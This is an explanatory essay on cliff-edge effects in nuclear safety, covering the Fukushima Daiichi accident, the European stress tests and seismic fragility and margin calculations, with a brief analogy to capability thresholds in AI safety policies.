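# Cliff-Edge Effects: What Fukushima and the Nuclear Stress Tests Suggest About AI Capability Thresholds

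## What is a cliff-edge effect, and how did Fukushima Daiichi reach one?

A cliff-edge effect is an abrupt change to a much worse state after a small change in some condition. Nuclear safety engineers use the term for a plant that copes well with every event up to a certain severity but loses most of its protection at once when an event is slightly more severe. The best-known case is the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan in March 2011. A tsunami rose above the plant's ground level, and within about 15 minutes several layers of safety equipment stopped working. Three reactor cores melted over the following days. European regulators then ran "stress tests" to assess how far beyond its design assumptions each plant could cope. The same question can also be put to developers of artificial intelligence, whose safety policies depend on levels fixed in advance too.

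### The terms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes international standards for nuclear safety and a glossary of the terms in them. The current edition of the glossary is interim because usage of some terms, mostly those about security, still differs between documents.

IAEA (2022) describes a plant's design basis as the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account, under set criteria, so that the plant can withstand them without exceeding authorised limits. For flooding, the design basis is essentially a height of water. A beyond-design-basis event is more severe than the events designers chose to defend against, or involves a combination of failures they left out.

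Engineers usually build in some margin between the conditions they expect or design for and those at which something fails, so exceeding the design conditions need not cause an accident. The term "cliff edge" describes what can happen where that margin runs out. The IAEA defines a cliff-edge effect as severely abnormal conditions that follow when a small deviation in a parameter, or a small variation in an input, moves a facility abruptly from one status to another. This definition doesn't require the margin to be thin, so a plant with metres to spare can still have a cliff edge.

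The main protection against single failures is defence in depth, a series of independent layers arranged so that if one fails the next still works. The glossary lists five levels:

1. Prevent departures from normal operation.
2. Detect and control the departures that happen anyway.
3. Use safety systems to bring the plant back to a safe state before the core suffers damage.
4. Stop a severe accident from getting worse, and limit its consequences.
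5. Reduce the harm from any large release of radioactive material.

The scheme depends on the levels being independent. If one event can disable several of them at once, which engineers call a common cause failure, having many levels is little reassurance.

These definitions describe changes in the plant itself. *Development of Seismic Countermeasures Against Cliff Edges for Enhancement of Comprehensive Safety* (Takada, Itoi and colleagues, 2019) calls such changes physical cliff edges and proposes a second category, knowledge-oriented cliff edges. A physical cliff edge is a sudden change in a system's state when the load on it increases slightly. One of the paper's examples is a building on earthquake-isolating bearings that moves far enough to strike its outer wall. A knowledge-oriented cliff edge is the limit of the conditions under which engineers' data, theories and simplifying assumptions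 hold. Beyond that limit, a model may still produce numbers, but nobody has good grounds for trusting them.

It's debatable whether this second idea deserves the name, since nothing in the plant changes abruptly when a model stops applying. But it explains how people can be close to a physical cliff edge without knowing it. A safety margin compares what the plant can withstand with what engineers expect it to face, and at Fukushima that expectation was badly wrong.

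### The accident, step by step

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran Fukushima Daiichi, which had six reactors. On 11 March 2011, Units 1, 2 and 3 were operating, and Units 4, 5 and 6 were shut down for inspection and refuelling. The IAEA Director General's 2015 report describes how the accident unfolded.

At 14:46 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast. Sensors detected the shaking and the three operating reactors shut down automatically, ending their chain reactions. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, because the material that has built up inside it continues to decay. Cooling systems remove that heat, and most of them need electricity to run or at least to be controlled.

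The earthquake also damaged power lines and substation equipment, and the plant lost all grid power. The IAEA classes this loss as within the design basis, and the plant responded as designed. Emergency diesel generators started automatically and restored power in all six units.

So far the defences had worked, even though the shaking was stronger than planned for. At Unit 2 the peak east–west acceleration was 550 Gal (a Gal is one centimetre per second squared), compared with 438 Gal in TEPCO's assessment, as revised in 2008. The Japanese parliament's inquiry suggested that the earthquake might have disabled generators at Unit 1. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* rejects this because recorded data show that the generators failed immediately after the seawater pumps, which points to the tsunami.

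The first wave arrived at 15:27 and reached a height of 4–5 m. TEPCO had built the seawalls for a 5.5 m tsunami, and they stopped it. About ten minutes later, a second wave reached 14–15 m and covered the site. It wrecked the seawater pumps at the shore, which carried heat from the plant to the ocean and cooled most of the diesel generators. It also flooded the reactor and turbine buildings, where it soaked generators, power panels and switchgear (the equipment that routes electricity around the plant) on the ground floor and below.

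Units 1 to 5 had now lost all alternating-current power, from both the grid and their own generators, a condition called a station blackout. The plant had backup batteries that could supply direct current for about eight hours in such an event. But the flood also reached the batteries, panels or connections in Units 1, 2 and 4, and direct current failed there within 10–15 minutes. Without it, the operators of Units 1 and 2 could not read the water level or pressure in their reactors. The emergency procedures relied on working control-room instruments, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety of U.S. Nuclear Plants* (2014), and the staff ended up wiring batteries from vehicles into the control panels.

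What followed differed a good deal from unit to unit:

- **Unit 1** had an isolation condenser, a cooling loop that works by gravity without a pump. Operators had been switching it on and off, as their procedures required, to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and it happened to be off when the wave hit. Valves inside the containment then closed by design when their control power failed, so later attempts to restart the loop did nothing. Fire pumps could inject water only below about 8 bar, while the reactor stood near 70, and the valves that could have lowered the pressure also needed power. IAEA estimates that core damage began 4–5 hours after the tsunami.
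- **Unit 2** had a pump driven by the reactor's own steam. Its design called for at least four hours of operation. It ran for about 68, with no battery power and no operator touching it. The core began to melt about 76 hours after the tsunami.
- **Unit 3** kept its batteries, because the water did not reach them, and its steam-driven systems ran for about a day and a half. Operators then shut down the last of these, fearing that it would break and leak, and found that they could not open the relief valves to let in water from a low-pressure pump. Melting began at about 43 hours.

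The containment vessels of all three units eventually failed. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4, having reached Unit 4 through shared ventilation. The government extended the evacuation zone to 20 km.

### Why ground level was the edge

The natural ground at the site was 30–35 m above the local sea-level datum. TEPCO dug it down to 10 m for Units 1 to 4 and 13 m for Units 5 and 6, and put the seawater pumps at 4 m. A low site gave firmer rock for the foundations and easier access for ships, but the IAEA thinks TEPCO chose it mainly because it made cooling water cheaper to pump. TEPCO thought this was safe because its design-basis tsunami was only 3.1 m, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached in 1960 at a port 50 km to the south.

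Comparing the successive estimates with those two elevations shows how the margin changed. The heights come from the IAEA reports, and the differences are calculated from them.

| Estimate or event | Tsunami height | Against the pumps (4 m) | Against the ground at Units 1–4 (10 m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original design basis, 1966 | 3.1 m | 0.9 m below | 6.9 m below |
| TEPCO reassessment, 2002 | 5.7 m | 1.7 m above | 4.3 m below |
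| TEPCO reassessment, 2009 | 6.1 m | 2.1 m above | 3.9 m below |
| TEPCO trial calculation, 2007–2009 | about 15 m | about 11 m above | about 5 m above |
| Second wave, 11 March 2011 | 14–15 m | 10–11 m above | 4–5 m above |

There were two edges, and the lower one mattered less. A 9 m wave would probably have destroyed the seawater pumps, and without them the water-cooled generators would have overheated. But the basements, which held the batteries and switchgear, would have stayed dry. Units 2, 4 and 6 each had one air-cooled generator, and TEPCO had installed power links between Units 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, so on paper each pair would have kept one source of power. The tsunami came close to testing this at Fukushima Daini, a sister plant 12 km to the south. The wave there was about 9 m high, and the plant stands at 12 m. Water flooded parts of the site, but all its reactors reached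 a safe shutdown.

Once water rises above 10 m, it reaches the doors and vents and runs down into whatever lies below them. At Fukushima Daiichi, that included most of the equipment that the first three levels of defence depended on. The fourth level, managing a severe accident, needed instruments and valves that ran on the same flooded power supply. Eleven of the twelve generators in service that afternoon failed, and another one in the same basement would not have helped.

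The IAEA contrasts flooding with earthquakes. Japanese engineers calculated seismic loads in several ways and designed for the most demanding result, so an earthquake somewhat stronger than the design assumed used up some of the safety margin but did little damage. Flood protection has no comparable margin, because water only slightly above the design level can get inside the buildings.

The accident is a slightly awkward example of the textbook definition because the wave rose 4–5 m above ground level, not a few centimetres, and was more than twice as high as TEPCO's latest official estimate. The cliff edge came from the plant's layout. A wave of 11 m would plausibly have done much the same damage as one of 15 m, and a wave of 9 m far less.

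The equipment that survived supports this reading. One generator at Unit 6 kept supplying that unit because it was air-cooled and stood, with its connections, above the flood in a separate building. By the next morning, workers had run a line from it to Unit 5. Neither reactor suffered core damage, though both had also been shut down for some time and were producing less heat. The air-cooled generators for Units 2 and 4 also survived the flood, but they were useless because their switchgear was in a basement.

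### What TEPCO knew beforehand

Takada and colleagues treat the underestimated tsunami as the accident's knowledge-oriented cliff edge. Based on about 300 years of data, seismologists believed this coast would not produce an earthquake much above magnitude 8.5. The shore near the plant had also seen only modest tsunamis in recent centuries. This fortunate but scarce experience, as Takada and colleagues call it, led people to underestimate the threat.

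Between 2007 and 2009, however, TEPCO produced a more accurate estimate in trial calculations, using an earthquake model that a government research body had proposed in 2002. According to the IAEA report, the model placed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast and gave a tsunami run-up of around 15 m, enough to flood the main buildings. TEPCO could therefore get the height right without foreseeing a magnitude 9 earthquake. TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), decided that the matter needed more study. TEPCO took no interim precautions, and NISA did not ask for any.

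In *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Acton and Hibbs (2012) base their case partly on this episode. They date the simulations to 2008 and say they modeled a repeat of an earthquake in 869, whose tsunami had left sediment far inland. Researchers had concluded from such layers of sediment that massive tsunamis flooded the region about once every thousand years. TEPCO reported the simulation results to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

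TEPCO replied that it had doubted the simulations' reliability and meant to pursue them with the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. Acton and Hibbs found no sign that this had happened, but the later IAEA report states that the society's review was under way in March 2011. The IAEA report is probably more reliable on this point. But while an ongoing review is a reason to delay an expensive seawall, it is a poor reason to leave the generators unprotected for two years or more.

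Acton and Hibbs concede that hindsight is a problem for their argument, and they write that better practice "might", rather than "would", have predicted the wave. Their other claim, that TEPCO could have protected the plant against a flood of whatever height, is stronger because it doesn't depend on a forecast. They list measures such as moving generators uphill and sealing the rooms that held emergency power, and they point to Tokai-2, a plant about 160 km further south. Its owner was partway through walling and sealing two pits that held seawater pumps. Water entered one pit through unsealed pipe openings, and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators. The sealed pit stayed dry, and the other two generators kept running.

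In MIT Technology Review's *What We Learned About Nuclear Safety from Fukushima*, the nuclear engineer Edward Blandford takes the same view. He says that blaming an undersized seawall is "the wrong way to look at it", and that backup equipment in waterproof vaults or on higher ground would most likely have averted the accident. An independent Japanese commission cited in the article offered one explanation for the inaction. It concluded that power companies had promised the public absolute safety, and that visible upgrades would have called the promise into question.

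Developers of advanced AI face a similar problem. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Its developer protects it with safeguards, which are measures to stop people from misusing or stealing it, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or strict control over who can copy the model's files. Several developers also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. One example is being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. People set these thresholds in advance, like the flood height in a design basis, using the tests and forecasts they have. Going slightly past what the developer planned for could remove a little of the protection or most of it.

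## What did the European stress tests ask, and what did they find?

Within two weeks of the accident, on 24–25 March 2011, the European Council, the regular summit of EU heads of state and government, called for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the EU. The resulting stress tests avoided the question that had delayed TEPCO, which was whether a much larger tsunami was realistic. Operators had to assume that their protection had failed, however unlikely that was, and work out what would happen next and how quickly. An AI developer could ask the same thing about its safeguards. The stress tests worked fairly well for the loss of power and cooling, but for floods and earthquakes, most countries did not do what the regulators had asked.

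### Assume the loss, then look for the edge

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) published a draft specification on 21 April 2011. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), whose members are senior officials from national regulators and the European Commission, agreed the final version in May. According to the French regulator, ASN (2011), the main additions concerned the timetable, peer review and transparency, so WENRA's technical method seems to have changed little.

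A stress test, in WENRA's *"Stress tests" specifications* (2011), is a targeted reassessment of a plant's safety margins in the light of Fukushima. Operators had to assume that the plant lost its lines of defence one after another, "irrespective of the probability of this loss", and that the measures for managing the situation then failed progressively too. For electricity, the sequence went like this:

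1. The plant loses the grid. The operator states how long its own generators can run without outside help.
2. The plant also loses its ordinary backup generators. The operator states how long the batteries last, how long the site has before severe fuel damage becomes unavoidable, and when the main cliff edges occur.
3. The plant also loses any backup source of a different kind, and the operator answers the same questions again.

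At each blackout stage, operators also had to list the equipment and people who could help, and how long they would take to connect everything. Operators worked through a similar sequence for the loss of the ultimate heat sink, which is where a plant's heat ends up, usually the sea or a river. They assumed first that the plant had lost its main heat sink, and then that it had also lost any alternative, such as a lake. In a further case, the plant lost its main heat sink during a station blackout.

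For earthquakes and floods, the operator first gave the design basis and the reasons for it. Then it had to estimate how strong an earthquake or how high a flood the plant could take before severe fuel damage became unavoidable, and identify the weak points, including which buildings and equipment the water would reach first. For floods, ENSREG wanted operators to raise the assumed water level in steps past the design basis and check what failed. The last question was usually what change to equipment, procedures or organisation would prevent the cliff edge, or at least make the plant more robust.

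WENRA gave two examples of a cliff edge: the point at which significant flooding of the plant begins, and the point at which the batteries run out in a blackout. Operators measure the margin before flooding in metres and the margin before the batteries run out in hours, and they turned out to be much better at measuring the battery margin.

Operators had to assume, based on Fukushima, that the event affected every reactor and every store of used fuel on the site at once, that the reactors were in the least favourable state their operating rules allowed, and that damage around the site could delay help. WENRA did not ask them to show again that their ordinary safety systems worked, because licensing had covered that. Because of the deadline, it also let them rely on existing studies and engineering judgement.

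Because the tests ignored probability, a plant that would last two hours without power looks worse than one that would last ten, even if the first is far less likely to lose power. ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012) acknowledges that the method gives no easy way to rate how well a design prevents the loss in the first place. Still, ignoring probability seems worthwhile for finding cliff edges. TEPCO left its generators unprotected while it questioned its own 15 m tsunami estimate. An operator who must assume that the generators have already failed can't wait for such an estimate to be settled before considering what happens next.

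### Who carried out the tests

The work took less than a year and had three steps:

- **Operators** assessed their own plants and proposed improvements between June and 31 October 2011.
- **National regulators** reviewed those assessments, added requirements where they saw a need, and submitted national reports by 31 December 2011.
- **Peer reviewers** from across Europe examined the national reports from January to April 2012.

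Fifteen EU countries, Switzerland and Ukraine took part. The counts in the European Commission's *comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) add up to 165 reactors: 132 operating in the EU, 13 that EU countries had phased out since the tests began, 15 in Ukraine and 5 in Switzerland.

More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries worked on the third step. They sent over 2,000 written questions to the national regulators, then met in Luxembourg for two weeks in February, where each country presented its results on natural hazards, the loss of power and cooling, and the management of severe accidents. In March, teams of eight spent three or four days in each country and visited a plant of their choice. Nobody could review their own country. The board in charge thought the exercise was too demanding to repeat often.

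### How long a plant would last without power

For most reactors the limiting case was a station blackout. A pressurised water reactor keeps its cooling water from boiling and makes steam in a separate circuit, while a boiling water reactor, the type at Fukushima Daiichi, makes steam in the reactor itself. ENSREG reported the following times for a plant whose staff take no countermeasures.

| Situation in a station blackout | Time available without countermeasures |
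| --- | --- |
| Some boiling water reactors | 30–40 minutes to core heat-up |
| Large pressurised water reactor | about 1–4 hours to core heat-up |
| Small pressurised water reactor | around 10 hours to core heat-up |
| Advanced gas-cooled reactor | more than 10 hours to core heat-up |
| Pressurised water reactor, open for refuelling a few days after shutdown | about 1–3 hours to core heat-up |
| Used-fuel pool holding an entire core, with no water added | about 7–9 hours until the fuel may be uncovered |

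Core heat-up here means that the fuel has passed its safe operating temperature. Its metal cladding may then start to be damaged, and melting comes later. The refuelling case shows that a reactor can still be close to a cliff edge after it is switched off. Some maintenance requires a low coolant level, and ENSREG recommended that operators spend as little time as possible at that level because coping times are much shorter there.

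Batteries run the instruments, some small safety equipment and the emergency lights. They were typically designed to last 1–3 hours, less than Fukushima Daiichi's nominal eight. Some plants had tested theirs and found that 6–9 hours was more realistic. ENSREG also found batteries with a capacity of up to 12 hours, and one reported figure of 20 hours for a plant that would switch off less important loads.

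These times assume no repairs or mobile equipment, and most of the calculations were conservative. Countermeasures extend the times considerably. A pressurised water reactor with diesel-driven pumps to feed its steam generators could last more than 72 hours, or about 8–10 days with independent pumps from the fire-water system as well. Boiling water reactors with a steam-driven cooling system had enough water for more than 20 hours. But at some reactors, operators might have too little time to start any countermeasure. The Commission identified four, in two countries, where operators would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power, the heat sink or both.

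ENSREG did not ask for analysis beyond 72 hours. That limit looks a little short, given that Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi began to melt at about 76 hours. *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants* (Wenisch and Becker, 2012), which Greenpeace commissioned, similarly says that three days may not be enough if an earthquake or flood has also wrecked the roads.

The blackout times in the Czech national report assume that every other system keeps working and that no earthquake, fire or flood comes just before or after the blackout. At Fukushima, the flood that caused the blackout also destroyed the switchgear and some of the batteries. A coping time can therefore be based on conservative assumptions about how fast the fuel heats up but optimistic ones about what equipment is left. ENSREG confirms that this part of its specification did not cover further failures on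 top of the loss of power and cooling, although reviewers did discuss them. Countries also differed in how cautious their assumptions were, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking plants.

By assuming that power was lost, the stress tests revealed some problems that are otherwise hard to see. Many valves move to a preset "safe" position when they lose power, and in a blackout that position can be the wrong one, as it was for Unit 1's isolation condenser. The reviewers also noted that an electrically locked turnstile might block staff who needed to reach a valve and turn it by hand.

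### The edges most countries did not look for

The other main result, quoted less often than the blackout times, is that much of the requested analysis of natural hazards was never done. Most countries described their design basis for earthquakes and floods reasonably well, but very few assessed cliff edges beyond it in the way ENSREG had asked.

The flooding instructions explicitly called for raising the assumed water level step by step, but only a small number of countries did so. For earthquakes, established methods exist for estimating how much extra shaking a plant can take, but nearly half of the countries used none of them. They cited generic margins instead, on the grounds that well-designed plants are usually stronger than they need to be. (ENSREG's report is slightly inconsistent here, since another passage states that "most countries" had not completed a formal analysis.) The assessments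 of extreme weather were weaker still. Some countries based even their design conditions on recent historical data, and there was little sign that any country had examined conditions more severe than those in its design.

The margins that countries did report were also measured from different baselines. ENSREG treats protection against a once-in-10,000-years event as good practice. Wenisch and Becker say that France had based its design earthquake on a recurrence period of 500 years and Germany on one of 100,000 years. If that is right, the same percentage margin above the design basis would represent very different levels of protection in the two countries.

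ENSREG gives several reasons for the gaps. Operators had only about five months. Some of the work, particularly on weather, had no generally recognised method, and regulators had not usually required anyone to study margins beyond the design basis. These are reasonable explanations for gaps in a first attempt, and many regulators told the reviewers that more work was under way or planned.

The remaining reason, which many countries gave, is harder to accept: a flood beyond the design basis was so rare that they did not need to evaluate one. The peer reviewers agreed where local geography made such a flood practically impossible, and that seems right, since a site can be out of the water's reach. An argument from low frequency alone is much weaker. The frequency estimate comes from the same data and models as the design basis, so if those are wrong, as TEPCO's were, both are wrong. Asking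 how high the water would have to be was meant to avoid relying on that estimate, but countries that dismissed such floods as too rare relied on it anyway.

ENSREG recommended that regulators consider asking for the missing flood studies, except at sites with "overwhelming evidence" that a worse flood was extremely infrequent. It was firmer on severe accidents, advising against leaving out a scenario because its estimated risk was low, especially if the consequences would be very serious.

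There is decent evidence that the missing work would have been worth doing. Countries that properly studied conditions beyond the design basis found relevant improvements, and ENSREG judged the flood exercise practicable. Even countries that skipped this work thought about the matter informally and came up with improvements, such as raising the openings into protected rooms.

By April 2012, European regulators knew roughly how many hours each type of reactor would last after a total loss of power, but in most countries they had not worked out how much flooding would cause one.

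### The critics and the regulators' answer

The European Council had asked for a "comprehensive" assessment, but WENRA proposed a "targeted" one. Greens/EFA, the alliance of green and regionalist parties in the European Parliament, warned in *"Stress test" specifications proposal by the WENRA Task Force* (5 May 2011) that the proposal would not meet the Council's goal. In a later statement, *Nuclear stress tests*, the group's leaders also objected that participation was voluntary and that the process lacked independence.

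Wenisch and Becker develop both complaints. On scope, they object that the tests ignored ageing equipment, fires inside the plant, human error, staff training and the quality of safety management. Ageing is probably the most serious omission, because the 30 reactors in their review were 28 years old on average, and a coping time holds only if the pumps and valves it relies on work. The tests also left out off-site emergency response, although 47 EU plants had more than 100,000 people living within 30 km. Greenpeace (2012) complained that nuclear regulators and security authorities each treated off-site response as the other's job. Deliberate attacks were left to a separate group of security experts. The environmental networks EEB and NTW (2022) later described the omission of off-site response and deliberate attacks as a "black hole" in the tests.

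Operators wrote the assessments on which everything else depended, and they had a financial interest in not finding expensive problems. National regulators then reviewed plants that they themselves had approved for years. Most of the peer reviewers were also regulators, and Wenisch and Becker doubted that they would criticise colleagues in public. Wenisch and Becker expected the peer review to catch only obvious deficiencies, partly because they thought that properly checking the operators' engineering judgements would take years, while the timetable gave national regulators two months.

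The specification also set no minimum margin and no consequences for a plant that fell short. Germany's Reactor Safety Commission, by contrast, had defined a basic level and three higher levels of robustness for its national test. The European Commission reported that national regulators had found no technical reason to shut down any plant in Europe, but without a standard, it's hard to say what result would have justified a shutdown.

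The regulators replied in ENSREG and the European Commission's *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012). They called the exercise rigorous, pointed to its three stages, and noted they had published every national report in English and held a public meeting. They also argued that the results on loss of power and cooling were useful for events the tests had not studied directly, such as an aircraft crash. That last argument is partly convincing. A reactor without power heats up at the same rate whatever caused the power loss, but a crash could also break pipes and walls assumed to be intact in the calculation.

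The general defence of the tests' limited scope was that other reviews covered the remaining issues. WENRA had said so at the start, and ENSREG wrote that the tests could not replace the detailed work of national regulators, who already reassess each plant about every ten years. That is a fair answer to the charge that nobody was looking at ageing pipes, but it also means that, as Wenisch and Becker argued, the stress tests alone could not show that a plant was safe.

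The best evidence for the regulators' independence is the peer review itself. The reviewers reported that most countries had failed to do an important part of what ENSREG had asked, and they would hardly have put this in writing if the tests had been purely a public relations exercise. But they had no power to correct it. Their findings were for national regulators to "consider", and those regulators kept the legal authority. Austria, which had proposed the tests, abstained when ENSREG approved the report, according to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight* (2012). The EU's energy commissioner, Günther Oettinger, responded to the report by announcing more plant visits.

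### What later follow-up found

The Commission counted hundreds of technical upgrades resulting from the tests, affecting practically every plant, and estimated their cost at €10–25 billion for the EU's reactors. Some of this work was overdue, since the tests showed that many plants had still not fully implemented measures countries had agreed on after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

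Each country wrote a national action plan, and experts reviewed the plans together at a workshop in Brussels in April 2013, which ENSREG (2013) summarised. Progress after that was uneven. France's regulator, ASN, published its final account, *Closure report of the stress tests NAcP*, in December 2020. ENSREG published summary reports in 2019, 2021 and 2024 and plans no more. However, the European Commission notes that some countries still have open actions, about fifteen years after the accident.

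In 2014 the EU also amended its nuclear safety directive to require a safety review of each installation at least every ten years and a joint peer review of a chosen topic at least every six. The first two peer reviews covered ageing (2017–2018) and fire protection (2023–2024), two topics that critics had complained in 2012 were missing from the stress tests.

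## How do nuclear engineers measure the distance to failure?

Nuclear engineers can express a plant's distance from failure as the extra load it could take, the time it would last without help, or the number of independent protections it has left. Extra load is the hardest to calculate. Engineers have established methods for calculating it for earthquakes, but these work much less well for floods. Nearly half of the countries in the stress tests did not use them even for earthquakes.

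### How much more load the plant could take

The IAEA's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) defines the design margin as the gap between the design-basis event and the event just severe enough to start compromising a safety function. The agency presents the publication as expert opinion, not as a consensus of its members. For earthquakes, engineers usually state the severity of both events as peak ground acceleration, the strongest acceleration the ground reaches. They measure it in g, the acceleration of gravity (1 g is about 981 Gal).

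Engineers traditionally size each wall, pipe and pump to meet the limits in a design code during the design earthquake, without calculating how much more it could withstand. Most items end up stronger than they need to be. Concrete keeps hardening after the 28 days at which designers rate its strength, and a wall thick enough for an aircraft crash may be far stronger than an earthquake requires. Ageing reduces this extra strength. A plant normally still has some margin, as Fukushima Daiichi did against the shaking, but nobody knows how much without a separate assessment.

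In a seismic margin assessment, engineers estimate the strongest earthquake in which they are highly confident the plant would keep its basic safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat and containing radioactive material. They draw on tests, calculations, records of how equipment survived past earthquakes, and considerable judgement. They must also combine the strengths of many components into one figure for the whole plant, which usually reveals its weak points.

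### The fragility curve

A fragility curve shows the probability that something fails at each level of load. It can describe one pump or a whole plant. Failure need not mean collapse, since an electrical relay whose contacts chatter during the shaking may also stop a system from doing its job. For earthquakes, three numbers define the curve:

- The median capacity is the acceleration at which the probability of failure is 50%.
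- The spread for randomness reflects differences between earthquakes. Two earthquakes with the same peak acceleration can shake a building quite differently, and more research will not change that.
- The spread for limited knowledge reflects what engineers don't know about the plant, such as the exact strength of its materials, the properties of the soil and the accuracy of their own methods. Better tests and analysis can reduce it.

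Engineers assume capacity follows a log-normal distribution, so each spread is a standard deviation of the natural logarithm of capacity. With a spread of 0.24, about two-thirds of cases fall within a factor of 1.27 of the median.

Because engineers are unsure of the median itself, they draw a family of curves. They are 95% confident that the plant is at least as strong as the 95% confidence curve implies. The usual measure of seismic margin is the acceleration at which this pessimistic curve reaches a 5% probability of failure. Engineers call this acceleration the HCLPF capacity, short for "high confidence of low probability of failure".

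In a normal distribution, 5% of cases lie more than about 1.65 standard deviations below the median. The calculation applies this step once for each spread:

HCLPF capacity = median × exp(−1.65 × (randomness spread + knowledge spread))

Suppose a plant is designed for a 0.2 g earthquake and has a median capacity of 0.9 g, with a randomness spread of 0.24 and a knowledge spread of 0.32.

1. Allowing for limited knowledge gives 0.9 × exp(−1.65 × 0.32), or about 0.53 g. This is the median of the pessimistic curve.
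2. Allowing for randomness as well gives 0.53 × exp(−1.65 × 0.24), or about 0.36 g. This is the HCLPF capacity.
3. Dividing by the design earthquake gives 0.36 ÷ 0.2, a margin of about 1.8.

The engineers can therefore claim that the plant withstands 1.8 times its design earthquake, although their best estimate is that it has a 50% chance of failing at 4.5 times the design earthquake.

They can also combine the two spreads into one by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is 0.4. This gives a single mean curve, and the HCLPF capacity lies close to its 1% point. The probabilities for the example plant, calculated from that curve, rise fairly gently:

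| Peak ground acceleration | Multiple of the design earthquake | Probability of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 g | 1 | about 0.01% |
| 0.36 g | 1.8 | about 1% |
| 0.5 g | 2.5 | about 7% |
| 0.9 g | 4.5 | 50% |

### What uncertainty does to the margin

The formula penalises ignorance. If only the knowledge spread changes, and the best estimate of the plant's strength stays at 0.9 g, the margin that engineers can claim changes a lot:

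| Knowledge spread | HCLPF capacity | Margin over 0.2 g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.16 | 0.47 g | 2.3 |
| 0.32 | 0.36 g | 1.8 |
| 0.48 | 0.27 g | 1.4 |
| 0.64 | 0.21 g | 1.1 |

A plant that is probably stronger can even have a lower HCLPF capacity. With a median of 1.2 g and a knowledge spread of 0.64, the HCLPF capacity is only 0.28 g. This seems right for a safety measure, because an operator who wants to claim more margin has to strengthen the plant or learn more about it. However, the knowledge spread is itself an estimate that depends partly on expert judgement. Engineers who have overlooked a way for the plant to fail won't widen the spread to allow for it, so the method offers little protection against what Takada and colleagues call a knowledge-oriented cliff edge.

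The HCLPF capacity also doesn't show how steep the curve is beyond that point. Suppose a second plant has the same HCLPF capacity of 0.36 g but a combined spread of only 0.1. Its probability of failure would rise from 1% at 0.36 g to 50% at about 0.45 g, while the first plant's would not reach 50% until 0.9 g. Both plants would have a margin of 1.8, but the second would be much closer to a cliff edge.

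The IAEA notes that cliff-edge effects can produce unusually small spreads like this. Its simplified formulas assume a combined spread of 0.3 for a whole plant, which matches studies of 18 US plants. When the spread is smaller, those formulas can underestimate the margin needed, so engineers need to look for cliff edges separately.

### How much margin is enough

Many countries require new plants to withstand a fixed multiple of the design earthquake, typically between 1.5 and 1.67. The example plant would pass. According to the IAEA, these factors came from qualitative arguments about what was acceptable, given the margins reported for existing plants, rather than from a risk target.

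The alternative is to combine the fragility curve with a hazard curve, which shows how often each year earthquakes exceed each level of shaking at the site. Engineers multiply the frequency of each level by the probability of failure at that level and add up the results. For curves of typical shape, this has a short solution:

failures per year = (1/T) × (design level ÷ median)^K × exp(0.5 × (K × combined spread)²)

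Here T is the average number of years between earthquakes that reach the design level. K describes how quickly stronger earthquakes become rarer. It equals 1 ÷ log₁₀(R), where R is the factor by which shaking must increase for an earthquake to be ten times rarer.

Suppose shaking at the example plant's site reaches 0.2 g once in 10,000 years on average. If shaking twice as strong is ten times rarer, the formula gives about one failure in 600,000 years. The plant would comfortably meet a typical goal for new plants, which is at most one case of core damage from an external hazard in 100,000 years. But if shaking has to be five times as strong to be ten times rarer, the formula gives about one failure in 73,000 years, and the plant misses the goal. The building and its margin of 1.8 are the same in both cases, which suggests that one fixed multiple can't be right for every site.

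Risk calculations rely on hazard curves, which are very uncertain. The 5% and 95% bounds on how often a given level of shaking occurs commonly differ by a factor of 10 to 100. The resulting figure gives the regulator more information than a fixed multiple does, but it can look more precise than it is.

### Why floods fit the method badly

Extra strength does little to keep water out of a building, and analysts usually assume that equipment without special protection fails once it is under water. The fragility curve for a flood is therefore close to a step, with the probability of failure near zero until the water reaches an opening and near one soon afterwards.

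Suppose the design flood is 5 m and the lowest opening into a switchgear room is at 6 m, so the margin is 1 m. The room stays dry when the water is at 5.9 m but is filling at 6.1 m. Analysts can calculate how many minutes or hours the equipment has left from the size of the opening and the duration of the flood. A median and two spreads add very little here, because engineers can measure the height of the opening directly.

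Nearly all the uncertainty is in how high the water will come, so any caution has to go into the flood estimate. That estimate is usually weak because it mostly extrapolates from short historical records. Tide records go back 100 years at best, and records of extreme wind, which drives storm waves, often cover only about 50. Many countries nonetheless want a design flood that occurs no more than once in 10,000 years. The IAEA reports a debate about how far statistics alone can reasonably extrapolate from such data, and says that probabilistic assessment of tsunamis was not yet normal practice in 2024.

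The choice of data can matter more than the statistics. In *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events*, Liu (2025) averages historical tsunami heights from 1704 to 1933 to get 22.8 m, adds one standard deviation for uncertainty, and concludes that Fukushima Daiichi should have been designed for a 29.5 m tsunami. TEPCO's original figure was 3.1 m. Liu says the records come from the plant's vicinity, but Takada and colleagues show that the 1896 tsunami reached around 20 m on the coast further north and was much lower near the plant. Liu's average therefore probably reflects a more exposed stretch of coast. Whether to include that coast is a judgement about geology, and it changes the design height by a factor of almost ten.

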